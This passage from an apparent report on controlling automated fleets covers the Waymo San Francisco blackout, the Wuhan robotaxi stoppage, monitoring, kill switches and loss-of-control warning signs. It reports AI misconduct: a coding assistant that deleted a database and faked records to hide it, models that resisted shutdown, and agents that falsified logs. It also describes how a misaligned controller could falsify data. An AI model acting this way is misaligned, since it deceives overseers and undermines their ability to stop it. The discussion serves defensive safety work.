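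The firms sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators can't easily show that customers have been harmed. By the time people realise that the firms' aims don't include human survival, they depend on the firms for their basic needs, and the firms' facilities are well defended. The web of firms keeps growing and gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines mostly don't.

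Critch gives three versions of this story. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and prosper until other countries loosen theirs. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates fastest. Critch concludes that fixing one company or one AI system might not help, because another would take its place, so he would also reduce the competitive pressure.

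Competition probably could not do this by itself. A firm whose AI faithfully served its owners would also automate and trade with the others, but its owners need water to drink, so they would have reason to stop it before the water ran out. The exception is if each firm gained from what it took while everyone shared the loss, a familiar problem that governments have sometimes solved with quotas and property rights. The story therefore depends on either AI with the wrong aims or governments that can no longer enforce rules. Critch includes both. The firms' real goals are in software that nobody can read, and in the third version governments could shut the firms down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

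Oxygen is much less scarce than farmland or fresh water. Burning fuel at today's total rate of energy use, about 20 terawatts (TW), would take around 25,000 years to use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, though the carbon dioxide would do serious harm long before that. Farms and cities already pump some groundwater faster than rain refills it. Many firms are under pressure to automate, but no group of firms can yet supply itself without human workers.

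### When industry's heat does harm

Even an industry that served people well would give off heat, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how this heat would affect a planet if energy use kept growing. In 2022, humanity used energy at a rate of 20 TW, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat now makes almost no difference to the global climate.

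Six doublings would raise 20 TW to 1,280 TW. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, so 1,200 TW would add about 1 percent, or 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as greenhouse gases do now. The planet would warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. In simplified form, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming is

*ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1]*

where *T₀* is the present average temperature, about 288 kelvin (15 °C), and *q* is the added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. With *q* at 0.01, the warming is about 0.7 °C. This is probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations, the formula gave 0.36 °C and the simulations 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

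If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about two centuries to double six times. At the pace Binder models for the United States, it might take 12 to 15 years from full automation, provided that the rest of the world grew the same way.

The energy in coal, oil and uranium stays stored until people release it, so all of it adds new heat. Carbon dioxide from coal and oil would do damage much sooner than the heat, since burning them at 60 times today's rate would emit as much in one year as people now emit in 60. Heat would therefore be the main climate limit only for an economy that ran largely on nuclear power.

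Most of the sunlight that a solar panel captures would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat wherever a machine uses it. The panel adds heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected back into space. If the ground reflects 30 percent of sunlight and the panel reflects 10 percent, the extra heat equals 20 percent of the sunlight that hits the panel. Today's panels turn about the same share into electricity, so on pale desert sand the extra heat can roughly equal the electricity they produce. On dark ground there may be almost no extra heat.

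Solar power also needs space. At 40 watts per square metre, a fair average for today's panels, 1,200 TW would take 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots on 5 percent of its sunlight, or 10,000 TW. Supplying that with today's panels would take more than all the land on Earth. Nuclear plants could supply it in far less space, but the formula gives a warming of almost 6 °C.

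Waste heat is better seen as a limit on growth than as a likely cause of sudden destruction. The physics is well established, but serious harm would require industry to double several more times after the warming had become obvious. People would have to want that growth, or be unable to stop it because they had already lost control in one of the ways Christiano and Critch describe. Energy use is also among the easiest things to monitor, and it currently shows no sign of doubling every year.

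## Would people notice in time, and could they keep up?

Staff can change the time until someone intervenes effectively more easily than the other two factors that determine damage. That time depends on how soon they notice a failure and how many machines they can handle at once. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested both, when Waymo's robotaxis sent requests for help faster than people could answer them.

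### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut off 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross in turn. Sometimes the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

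They also worked for several hours in this outage. In its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says that some traffic signals were out by noon but its cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above the normal number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

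Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so when the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, it is counting stops rather than separate cars. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so cases, people had to fetch the car. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

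*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The filing does not attribute any deaths or injuries to these delays.

People on the street noticed the problem before Waymo acted on it. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way and had to spend time moving it. City dispatchers began calling Waymo's emergency-services hotline at around 3 p.m., two hours before the surge in requests, though some of the early stops may have had nothing to do with dark signals. The hotline soon became overloaded too. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher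 stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. The city had already had this trouble in June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response and the mayor had to send a text message.

### How a queue breaks down

A simplified queue shows how a fleet can quickly go from normal service to gridlock. The inputs are assumptions, not Waymo's figures. The fleet has 800 cars and 40 assistants. Each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 80 requests a minute. A car that sends a request stands still until it gets an answer.

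If each car requests help after 50 minutes of driving, the fleet makes about 16 requests a minute. That keeps eight of the 40 assistants busy, and about 1 percent of the cars are stopped at any moment. If dark traffic signals make each car request help after five minutes instead, the fleet would make about 145 requests a minute without a queue, but the assistants can answer only 80. The queue therefore grows until half the cars are in it and the 400 still moving make 80 requests a minute. Each car then waits five minutes for every five minutes it drives.

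With *N* cars, *c* assistants, *s* minutes per request and *T* minutes of driving between requests, the share of cars standing still is

*s / (T + s)* if the assistants can keep up, and

*1 − cT / (sN)* if they can't.

| Driving time between requests | Share of cars standing still |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 1% |
| 20 minutes | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 80% |

The staff in this example can handle five times the normal load. That is enough if the cars request help at unrelated moments, because a fivefold surge will then almost never happen. But a blackout makes all the cars request help in the same hour, and then there are far too few staff. Handling a request from every car every five minutes would take at least 73 assistants, 65 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

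Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. At 30 seconds per request, they could answer 140 a minute. The 829 cars from the blackout area would exceed that if each asked every five minutes, even if no other Waymo car asked anything. However, Waymo says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that an answer normally takes "a matter of seconds". At ten seconds per request, the same 70 people could answer 420 a minute, and each of the 829 cars would have to ask roughly every two minutes to overwhelm them.

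The published numbers don't fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had happened between noon and the suspension, and each had needed an answer, requests would have averaged about 20 a minute, which even the 40 assistants in the example could have handled. The requests may have come in a much sharper burst or taken much longer than usual to answer. Perhaps only some of the staff could help, since assistants handle only the types of request they have qualified for. Waymo has not disclosed how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

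Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford University's law school, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. In the simple queue, every answer gets one car moving, but in a real jam, answering a boxed-in car does not get it moving, and an assistant who sees only that car may not know which one to move instead.

According to the letter, Waymo plans its staffing from projections by city, time of day and distance driven. This should work well for independent requests, but a projection based on normal days won't account for an event that makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. The same problem could arise at a mine with a few people in its control room, or whenever something else stops many vehicles at once, as happened in Wuhan.

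### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out and tell the whole fleet. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. In the example, this would restore the long intervals between requests without any new staff.

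It also removes a human check, so if the software misjudges certain dark intersections, no person will see the mistake before a car crosses, and every car in the area will have the same instruction. Losing this check may matter little, because Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. This suggests that most requests are in effect false alarms, although the figure covers all types of request, not just dark signals. Assistants can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

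Waymo says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents. Its representatives apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026. But SFCTA reports that they would not say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote assistants the company had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

The California DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area, and Automotive Fleet reports that companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The rules also set licensing and training requirements for remote assistants and require companies to report immobilised cars. The emergency provisions have applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready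 for Another Emergency?* (2026) traces the 30-second limit to a state law from 2024, so the limit was not a reaction to the blackout.

These rules address the hotline more directly than the queue of cars waiting for an assistant. A company could answer every dispatcher's call within 30 seconds and still leave hundreds of cars in that queue. It could also direct its cars within two minutes to leave an area, but cars behind other stopped cars might be unable to move. SFMTA asked the state for broader measures: emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, joint exercises to test them, and data on where and for how long cars stop. The commission was still working on its own rules in September 2026, when one of its members proposed a first decision.

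The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the national road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But regulators would find it hard to decide how much backup is enough. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all seven refused to say. Without that number, nobody outside a company can do the queue calculation for its fleet.

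### Watching machines that don't ask for help

Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously and help only when a car sends a request. A car does this when its software registers uncertainty, so it would not alert them if it classified a closed freeway lane as open with high confidence. To catch such errors, an operator needs a way to monitor the fleet that doesn't depend on the machines reporting uncertainty.

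The simplest form of monitoring sets limits for each machine, such as a top speed or a permitted area, and uses a separate program to raise an alarm when a machine exceeds them. This works even for a single machine. These alarms would have helped little in San Francisco, because each car that waited at a dark intersection was doing what its designers intended, and the problem came from so many cars waiting at the same time.

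Another method is to compare the machines with one another. Suppose a mine's trucks normally need 40 metres to stop from a given speed, give or take 2 metres. A truck that needs 50 metres probably has a brake problem, and the comparison picks it out immediately. But if a faulty update makes every truck need 50 metres, no truck stands out and the comparison finds nothing wrong. If one truck missed the update and still stops in 40 metres, the comparison will flag that truck instead of the faulty ones.

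Operators can detect a fault shared by a whole fleet only by comparing the machines' behavior with something the fault doesn't affect, such as last month's stopping distances, a calculation of how far a truck should travel, or a few trucks that still run the old software. During the Blue Cut fire, many solar inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency in the same way, so comparing them with each other would have been little help to an operator. A frequency meter of a different design could have revealed the error.

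Operators can also watch the total number of requests. Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. In the example fleet, 16 requests a minute are normal. If requests arrive independently, an alarm set at 32 a minute would go off by chance every two or three days, and one set at 40 would do so less than once in five years. Forty a minute is half of what the assistants can answer, so operators would have some warning before a queue formed. In practice, requests bunch together in rain and rush hours, so the alarm would need a higher threshold or one that changes with conditions.

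All of this assumes that the data are true. If the fleet controller has a fault, or an attacker or a misaligned AI is running it, its reports may be false. Staff could check them against an independent sensor with its own power supply and its own link to the control room, such as a roadside radar that measures the trucks' speed. If the radar's readings reach staff only through the controller's screens, the controller can falsify them too.

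Logs need similar protection because an AI may falsify its own records, as some of the agents did around the time of the attack on Hugging Face. The operator can send each record straight to a separate computer that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. It can also include in each record a short code calculated from the one before, so that if someone changes an old record, the code in the next one no longer matches. A protected log can still contain entries that were false when written, so it should also include readings from sensors the controller can't reach. Someone outside the company may need access to the log too. Waymo says it logs every exchange between an assistant and a car, but it claimed confidentiality for its detailed data on stops, and San Francisco could not use the data to plan for the next emergency.

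More monitoring also means more false alarms. Suppose a program checks each of 1,000 machines once a minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. That is about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,000 a year. If a dangerous fault occurs once a year, the staff will soon learn that almost every alarm is false. Stopping one truck for ten minutes disrupts little work, but if every alarm stopped the whole fleet for ten minutes, the fleet would lose nearly two and a half hours a day. Managers would then probably raise the threshold or switch the program off. It makes sense to let a weak signal slow or stop one machine, and to require stronger evidence before stopping all of them.

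### Warning signs of a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI might behave normally until it had a reason not to, so an operator would want warning signs that appear before a truck goes the wrong way. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven. It uses a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, in which analysts decide beforehand what to look for and then record whether it happens. The report covers general-purpose AI, mainly language models and the agents built on them, and doesn't discuss fleets of machines. The last column of the table applies the seven signs to such fleets and is not part of the report's framework.

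| Warning sign | Meaning | What a fleet operator could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey | Very little |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people or other AI systems | How often staff waive a safety rule on the AI's advice |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | Differences between the AI's reports and independent sensors |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Stop orders and updates that fail or take effect late |
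| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or resources beyond what people allowed | New network connections, requests for permissions, commands to other machines |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | Harm that the AI's target leaves out, such as near-misses |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe in use | Results on the same tests after every update |

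Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the easiest to measure. A mine's fleet controller normally communicates with a short list of known machines, so a new connection should stand out more than it would on an office network. Drift is also fairly easy to measure if someone keeps the old test results.

Goal misgeneralisation takes more thought to detect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI learned a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the AI ignored it and went to the right-hand end. Its training score would have been the same whether it had learned to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. A mine that had tested its scheduling AI only on dry roads would have the same difficulty, so it would need to test the AI in unfamiliar conditions and record more than the tonnage.

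Scheming is the hardest to measure, because a scheming system would behave well under observation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for missing or inconsistent steps in an AI's written reasoning, but many fleet controllers don't produce any.

The framework also has severity levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the signs. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 there may also be isolated incidents in real use. At level 3, signs may appear consistently across different deployments or uses, or two or more may appear in the same system. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrections no longer work.

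Some cases fit several levels. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide what it had done. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. The combination of three signs, the concealment and the real harm all point to level 4, but an isolated incident belongs at level 2. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level applies today.

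A single operator could recognise level 3 if two signs appeared together in its own system. But it might miss a pattern across several mines unless mines using the same AI shared their incident reports, including any that might embarrass the supplier. The levels also leave out ordinary malfunctions. In the San Francisco blackout, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, but the event would probably count as level 0 because no car deceived anyone or resisted an order.

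Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the highest levels people may have too little time to contain a problem after detecting it. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests to Waymo and the suspension, and the cars were mostly standing still. Control room operators whose trucks were moving towards a hazard might have less than a minute, and could not wait for agreement on a severity level before stopping them.

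## Can a fleet be stopped without causing harm?

Stopping a machine prevents harm only if it stops in a safe place. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic on ring roads and other main roads in Wuhan, China. Some had passengers inside. The most likely explanation is that a safety precaution stopped them.

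### The stoppage in Wuhan

Police blamed a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. They said passengers had been able to leave the cars safely and nobody was hurt. A traffic police officer put the number of stalled cars at 100 or more. The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported some people sat in their cars for nearly two hours. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so about a tenth of it was reported stalled. The rest may have been parked or have stopped without blocking traffic.

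According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, the cars stopped on the spot because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. Stopping was their minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is what a driverless car does when it can't safely continue its trip. This is consistent with a passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), in which customer service told the passenger that there was a network fault. Neither account comes from an official investigation. The city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings, but in early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause. If the commentary is right, every car may have had working sensors and brakes and done what its designers intended.

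Reports also conflict on whether there were collisions. The Spanish news agency EFE, in Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), reported no accidents or injuries. The commentary describes several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not avoid the stopped cars, and a Korean newspaper article also mentions such collisions. The police statement ruled out only injuries, so minor crashes would be compatible with it. A driver at 80 km/h needs about 70 metres to stop on a dry road, so a car stopped in a fast lane is a serious hazard at night or just beyond a bend.

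Passengers had mixed success getting help. The one quoted by FintecDaily pressed the emergency button, reached customer service in under 20 seconds and got out. Another pressed it several times and was cut off each time, then had to call the company more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Timing could explain the difference, because a helpline that can handle the first few calls can be overwhelmed minutes later, as Waymo's was in San Francisco.

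Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. National regulators then stopped issuing robotaxi licences, which kept every company in the industry, including competitors whose cars had not stopped, from adding cars, starting trials or expanding to new cities. The regulators completed a safety review in late June, and permits resumed city by city, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents saw Baidu's cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers, and by August people could order rides in three outer districts. Baidu therefore lost about four months of service in its largest market after a stoppage of a few hours.

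### What a car must do when it loses contact

China approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary 2024 standard. The industry ministry began work on it in 2025, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), so it was not simply a reaction to Wuhan.

The standard covers road vehicles at two levels of automation. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car needs no driver as long as it stays within set conditions. Robotaxis operate at this level. At both levels, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver.

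The standard also specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told the state news agency Xinhua that a level 3 car should stop at the side of the road, where it doesn't obstruct traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). Sun described the requirement for level 4 cars as stricter, because they should reach a safe area that is also out of the way of traffic. A robotaxi that stopped in the middle of a ring road would meet neither requirement.

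According to the commentary, the draft submitted for approval in June requires a car to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre using only its onboard system if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. A rule of this kind directly addresses the reported cause of the Wuhan stoppage, because a lost connection would no longer justify leaving a car in a live lane.

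It deals less well with many cars stopping at once. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가* (김, 2026) reports an argument by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that a safe stop may be right for one car but can endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars do it together. A lay-by with room for three cars is a safe area only for the first three to arrive. A test of one car on a closed track would not reveal this problem, but a simulation in which every car in a district lost contact at the same moment could.

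Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists 18 vehicle makers and a Baidu subsidiary among the standard's main drafters. It is normal for manufacturers to help write technical standards, since they know best how their systems fail, but this also gives them a say in how demanding the rules are.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three:

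- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. The machine coasts to rest or its brakes clamp.
- A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power to a large circular saw at once can leave its heavy blade spinning for a minute or more, whereas a motor that still has power can brake it within seconds. A category 1 stop is therefore safer for the saw, even though the power stays on longer. A category 2 stop suits a robot arm that has to hold a part in position while a worker clears a jam elsewhere. The standard does not allow category 2 stops for emergencies, because a machine whose motors still have power could start moving again.

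A controlled stop depends on the controller, which may be the part that has failed. Designers often guard against this with a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds, whether or not the machine has stopped.

These categories cover how a machine stops but not where. They suit a saw bolted to the floor, but a car that brakes smoothly to a halt in the fast lane has also made a controlled stop, even though stopping there is dangerous.

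### Machines that can't simply be switched off

A safe state depends on the machine and on what is around it. The table gives typical ones.

| Machine | Safe state | What may happen if all power is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Standing still with its brakes on, clear of exits | It stops, but may block other robots |
| Haul truck | Parked on level ground with its brakes on | It rolls away on a slope unless the brakes engage by themselves |
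| Car | Parked out of the way of traffic | It coasts to a halt in a live lane |
| Drone | On the ground, away from people | It falls |
| Furnace | Heating off, cooling on until the contents are drained or cold | The walls overheat, or the contents set solid inside |
| Chemical reactor | Supply of ingredients off, cooling and stirring on | The reaction continues and overheats |
| Grid inverter | Disconnected if faulty, otherwise connected and supporting the grid | One makes no difference, but many can cause a blackout |

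A haul truck with no brakes on a 10 percent slope would go from standstill to more than 50 km/h in 20 seconds. Manufacturers therefore fit parking brakes that use strong springs to hold the truck and hydraulic pressure to keep the brake off while the truck is running. If the pressure fails, the springs apply the brake. The truck can therefore lose power anywhere on the ramp without running away, although it may block the road for the trucks behind it.

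A drone has no equivalent, because it needs power to stay in the air. Without a parachute, a 10 kg drone that lost power at a height of 100 metres could hit the ground at up to 160 km/h. Hovering while it waits for instructions only postpones the problem, because a drone with ten minutes of battery left must land within ten minutes, even if it has received no instructions on where to land.

In a chemical reactor, the danger can grow after everything has been switched off. Suppose a reaction gives off enough heat to warm the contents by 2 °C a minute once the cooling stops, and its rate doubles with every 10 °C of warming. The first 10 degrees then take 3.6 minutes, the next 10 take 1.8 and the next 0.9. In this simplified model the temperature rises without limit within about seven minutes, though a real reaction would slow down as its ingredients ran out. To stop such a reactor safely, operators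 shut off the supply of ingredients and keep the cooling running on backup power. A fleet controller that switched off every pump on the site, including the cooling pumps, could cause a runaway reaction.

Inverters are a difficult case because shutting down is safe for a single inverter but not for thousands at once, as happened at California's solar plants during the Blue Cut fire.

### An order of priorities

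A machine that can't reach its ideal safe state needs a fallback. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a malfunctioning mobile robot should, in order of priority, avoid people, avoid critical infrastructure, and go to a safe area to wait for repair, such as a corner of a room, the side of a road or a landing area. They think a robot that has strayed into a crowded square could stop until its path is clear. A drone with nowhere to land would need somewhere to crash without killing anyone or destroying critical infrastructure.

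The order is sensible, but the Wuhan incident shows that its first rule can be hard to apply. By stopping, the cars avoided hitting anyone in front of them, but they also left their passengers in the middle of a busy road and put the drivers behind them at risk. Driving on to the next exit might have been safer for everyone if the cars could still see properly. A car that has lost its connection to the cloud can still drive, but one that has lost its cameras may not be able to, so the right way to stop depends on what has failed.

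Vermeer and colleagues write about robots that move, so their order needs an addition for machines that provide a service. An inverter or a water pump can't move elsewhere to wait, and stopping it may harm people far away.

### Who else could press the switch?

Vermeer and colleagues would also require mobile robots to carry a receiver for wireless shutdown commands. Police could then stop a hijacked delivery robot before it reached a crowd. But anyone able to stop every machine could also do so by mistake or maliciously. The receiver would need to be at least as well protected as the fleet controller, because an attacker who obtained the shutdown command could use it without learning how to operate the robots.

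Manufacturers can already disable some machines remotely. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian soldiers had stolen combine harvesters and tractors from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, then found that someone had locked them remotely. A manufacturer, or a government with power over the manufacturer, could use the same kind of access against a customer.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. It cited people familiar with the matter and could not establish how many inverters had stopped or how this had affected the grid. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye, and there is no public evidence that it was a hostile act by a state. According to the same report, American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters.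 This is a reason to inspect more inverters, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the devices to shut down equipment.

The severity of such a shutdown depends on how much power the grid loses compared with its reserve. In August 2019, Britain's grid operator held roughly 1,000 MW of reserve. If a home solar inverter supplies 5 kW in full sun, 200,000 of them switching off together would use up that reserve. At night, the same command would have no immediate effect.

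In 2025, Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested whether manufacturers could access its buses remotely. It examined a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mine, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter reported that Yutong had remote access to the new bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus did not receive software over the air. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus. Such remote access is an ordinary feature of connected vehicles, and manufacturers also use it to deliver urgent software fixes.

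A rough calculation shows when a switch for a whole fleet is worth having. Let *p* be the probability that the fleet will need stopping in a given year, *D* the damage if nobody can stop it, *S* the cost of stopping everything, and *f* the probability that someone will use the switch wrongly that year. If a stop prevents all of the damage, the switch is worth having when

*p × (D − S) > f × S*

Suppose stopping all the trucks at a mine costs £1 million, a stop is really needed once in 100 years, and a mistaken or hostile stop happens once in ten years. A stop switch is then worth having only if the needed stop would prevent more than £11 million of damage. A collision between loaded trucks and a fuel store might well cause more than that. For a fleet of solar inverters whose sudden loss would cause a £1 billion blackout, the same probabilities give a threshold of £11 billion, and few inverter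 faults could do that much damage. The formula also overstates the switch's value, because an attacker would choose the moment when a stop does the most damage.

One way to lower *f* is to require two people to approve a stop of the whole fleet, while letting any member of staff stop a single machine. This makes accidental stops and sabotage less likely, but it delays a fleet-wide stop in a real emergency. *S* depends largely on how hard the machines are to restart, as Britain's stranded trains showed.

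### A stop that doesn't need the AI's cooperation

Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, including on a robot. Researchers at Google DeepMind attribute such results to ambiguous instructions, not a wish to survive. Ambiguity may not explain all of them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials even when explicitly told not to.

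A haul truck that keeps moving because its AI misunderstood an instruction is as dangerous as one whose AI ignored it, so the stop must not depend on the AI. If the stop button only sends the fleet controller a message to park the trucks, a faulty or misaligned controller can lose or delay it. The button can instead send its signal over a separate radio link to a device in each truck that releases the pressure holding the brakes off. Springs then clamp the brakes whatever the controller does. Staff can also test this arrangement properly, because the springs work the same way in a test as in an emergency, which may not be true of a misaligned controller.

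An independent stop is easy to build for a truck but much harder for a drone or a car, which has to find somewhere to land or pull over. The more sensing and decision-making the independent system does, the more software it needs and the more ways it can fail by itself. A reasonable compromise may be a small program that the main AI cannot change or switch off, with a single task such as steering to the roadside and braking. Chemical plants have long used separate equipment of this kind, called safety instrumented systems.

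Even a perfect brake can't prevent harm if the AI has already put the machine where stopping is dangerous, for example by flying a drone over a crowd. No AI is known to have done this to prevent a shutdown, but an AI that scored poorly in training whenever it was stopped might learn to prefer such places without anyone intending it. Operators can prevent this by keeping machines out of those places, and they have to enforce that limit outside the AI as well.

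### Who may order a stop, and who comes to help?

A reliable stop switch is of little use if staff don't know whether they are allowed to press it. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalating risks, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible ways of containing an AI, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem, which applies to industrial machines too.

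There is often much less time to stop a fleet than to stop a general-purpose AI system. Suppose a control-room operator has to ask a supervisor, who asks the site manager, who rings the manufacturer, and each step takes five minutes. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 10 km in those 15 minutes. The person on shift therefore needs the authority to stop the trucks without asking anyone, and needs to know that they won't lose their job over a mistaken stop made in good faith. Restarting can usually wait until a manager and an engineer agree that the cause is gone, except where people depend on the service.

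Outsiders may also need a way to order a stop, because they can be the first to see the danger. California now lets local officials order robotaxis to clear an area, but in most places a fire crew that wanted to stop a warehouse's robots would have to find an employee who knew how. Manufacturers are best placed to recognise a fault that affects many sites, but they can't see whether a particular site is safe to stop. For a furnace or a chemical plant, it would be better for the manufacturer to warn the people on site and let them decide than to send a stop command from abroad.

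After a fleet stops, people have to go to the machines. In Wuhan, passengers waited for Baidu's staff, and traffic police eventually got some of the passengers out. If 20 recovery crews each need half an hour per car, clearing 100 cars takes two and a half hours. Clearing 1,000, roughly Baidu's whole fleet in the city, would take 25 hours, and the crews would have to get through the traffic jam caused by the stopped cars.

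## How can a failure be kept small?

The fewer machines a failure reaches, the sooner people can fix it. An operator can often take measures in advance so that a failure reaches 50 machines instead of 1,000, or so that each machine does little harm when it fails. Safety engineers call these measures barriers. Unlike a stop switch, they work before anyone has noticed a problem. But a barrier that stops one kind of failure may not stop another, so most fleets need several.

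### Limits built into the machine

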